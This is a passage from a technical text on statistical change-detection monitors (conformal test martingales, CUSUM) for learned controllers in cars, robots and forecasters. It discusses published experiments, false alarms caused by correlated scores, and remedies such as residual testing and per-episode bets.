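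|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 steps | 4 steps | 9 steps |
| 10 minutes | 82 seconds | 13 steps | 9 steps |
| 1 hour | 8 minutes | 14 steps | 9 steps |
| 1 day | 3.3 hours | 17 steps | 9 steps |

After a day, the divided capital is less than a second slower than CUSUM. It has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas CUSUM will eventually raise one. The levels also have different meanings, since a CUSUM level of 100 would guarantee only that false alarms are at least ten seconds apart on average.

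The full method of Liu and colleagues learns its bets, and its memory use grows with the square of the number of steps. That is manageable for the 12,000 steps they timed, but hardly for the 864,000 steps in a day of robot operation. With a fixed bet, as in the table, the monitor needs only one running total.

### Early use in vehicles

Engineers applied these ideas to learned controllers before much of this theory existed. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a car that brakes automatically behind a stopped vehicle. A neural network estimates the distance from camera images, and a learned controller sets the brakes. They trained the network on images with little or no rain. In one run with heavier rain, its distance error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

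Their monitors combine many p-values by averaging bets of the form ε × p^(ε−1) over all ε between 0 and 1. The bet above uses ε = 0.5. One monitor scores each image by how badly a generative network reconstructs it. It draws several reconstructions, computes a p-value for each, and passes the combined evidence to a CUSUM-type rule. The other monitor scores an image by its distance from the centre of the training images in a learned representation, which gives only one p-value per image.

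For this second monitor, Cai and Koutsoukos noted that consecutive images are correlated, so the capital would rise continuously even in normal driving. They therefore multiplied only the bets from the last 5, 10 or 20 images. They claimed only that a short window may be close to exchangeable if the camera captures images much faster than the scene changes, not that these p-values are independent.

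The researchers tested both monitors on 108 normal episodes and 92 with heavy rain. Depending on the settings, the monitors raised false alarms in 0 to 2 of the normal episodes. They detected the rain in all 92 rainy episodes, after an average of 12 to 21 frames, or about one second at most. These results do not test a bound on the false-alarm rate, because the researchers searched for alarm levels that gave a short delay. Even an untuned monitor with no false alarms in 108 episodes could have a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.7%, at 95% confidence.

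The p-values have weaknesses too. Their formula does not count the new image, so an image that scores higher than the whole calibration set gets a p-value of 0, which, taken literally, makes the capital infinite. The calibration set held 2,040 images, about as many as in 15 braking episodes. If they came from consecutive frames, they provided no more information than a much smaller independent sample.

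In another test, painted lines on the road misled a self-driving controller. The monitors detected the lines in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in 69. The other 36 alarms were correct if the monitor is meant to detect novelty, but false if it is meant to predict crashes.

CODiT (Kaur et al., 2022) scores a whole window of time-series data instead of a single image. A network learns to recognise which transformation, such as reversing or speeding up, was applied to a normal window. A large error on a new window suggests that the window is unfamiliar. The detector repeats this with several random transformations and combines the p-values by Fisher's method, a standard test for independent p-values. CODiT's guarantee limits false alarms for one window, not for an unending run. Combining successive windows in the same way would not extend the guarantee, because the windows share a calibration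 set, which makes their p-values dependent. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that Fisher's method is invalid under this kind of dependence.

### Healthy machines with correlated scores

A conformal test martingale tests whether the scores are exchangeable, and on most healthy robots they are not. Suppose the pump has run quietly for 1,000 steps when a normal increase in load raises its scores. The first two scores under the new load are higher than all earlier ones and have p-values of about 0.0005 and 0.001. They multiply the capital by about 22 and 16, so a capital of 1 passes 100 within a fifth of a second. The test correctly detects that the scores are not exchangeable, but the alarm sends the operator to a healthy pump.

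Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured how many false alarms correlation alone can cause. They studied models that forecast 96 steps ahead. The targets of two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values, so their error scores are nearly the same. They simulated data without any harmful change, used the true model to compute the scores, and ran the test at a 5% level. The test raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh noise, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when the targets overlapped.

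A score that is still being learned also causes false alarms. In another simulation, the monitor estimated the size of the noise while it was running. As the estimate settled, the scores gradually rose and all 60 runs produced an alarm, compared with 1 to 3 runs when the estimate was held fixed. The system responded to false alarms by resetting parts of the forecaster, which could make its predictions worse.

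**Testing residuals** means betting on prediction errors instead of raw scores, which removes the correlation if the model captures it. The main weakness of prediction errors is that a lasting fault may barely change them after the first step, and accumulating evidence makes up for this. In the earlier pump example, a lasting fault raised the vibration by three standard deviations, but the prediction error by only about 0.2 after the first step. A 1% threshold on the error would then raise alarms at 1.7% of steps, an increase that would be hard to notice. A CUSUM monitor that bets on a shift of this size would typically reach the level of 288,000 in just under a minute.

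A monitor this sensitive also detects small flaws in the model. In Han and colleagues' experiments on real data such as electricity use and weather, the test raised alarms on the errors of forecasting models even when nothing was adapting. The calibration set must also be large. With only 100 calibration errors, Kuang and Xia's limit means that no monitor with a 1% bound could detect this fault with probability above about 42%.

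**Spacing the bets** means thinning the scores or summarising them in blocks, as in threshold calibration. Han and colleagues prove that taking forecasts 96 steps apart restores the guarantee for the scorer that knows the true model. On real data, the test raised an alarm in all 180 runs when it used every forecast, but in only 3 to 4% of the sequences that used every 96th. The drop does not prove that the real errors were exchangeable, and shorter sequences give the test fewer chances to raise an alarm. Spacing also slows detection. If bets on the pump must be a minute apart, collecting three p-values of 0.01 takes three minutes.

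**Betting once per episode** suits robots that perform separate tasks. The monitor takes the highest score of each episode, ranks it among those of earlier episodes and places one bet, so correlation within an episode doesn't matter. With 19 normal episodes, a single-episode threshold cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 5%, but the martingale built from these bets can keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. If wear in a robot arm's joints then pushes every episode's maximum above those 19, the alarm typically comes after about six episodes. This monitor cannot stop the episode in progress, so it complements a threshold monitor instead of replacing it.

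A harmless change between episodes, such as the new lamp, still triggers the alarm. *WATCH* uses weighted conformal p-values to adapt to mild changes in the inputs while still monitoring for harmful ones. Atarmla's result on faults that resemble tolerated drift also applies to martingales, so any such tolerance has the drawback described earlier.

To stop an episode in progress, the monitor can use its capital as a score. It starts each episode with a capital of 1 and bets at every step, using p-values from a fixed reference set. We then calibrate the alarm level on the maximum capital reached in each of a separate set of normal episodes. Correlation may push the capital into the millions in a normal episode, but it does the same in the calibration episodes, so the alarm level rises accordingly. The false-alarm bound no longer relies on Ville's inequality or on independent p-values, but it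 covers one episode instead of an unending run.
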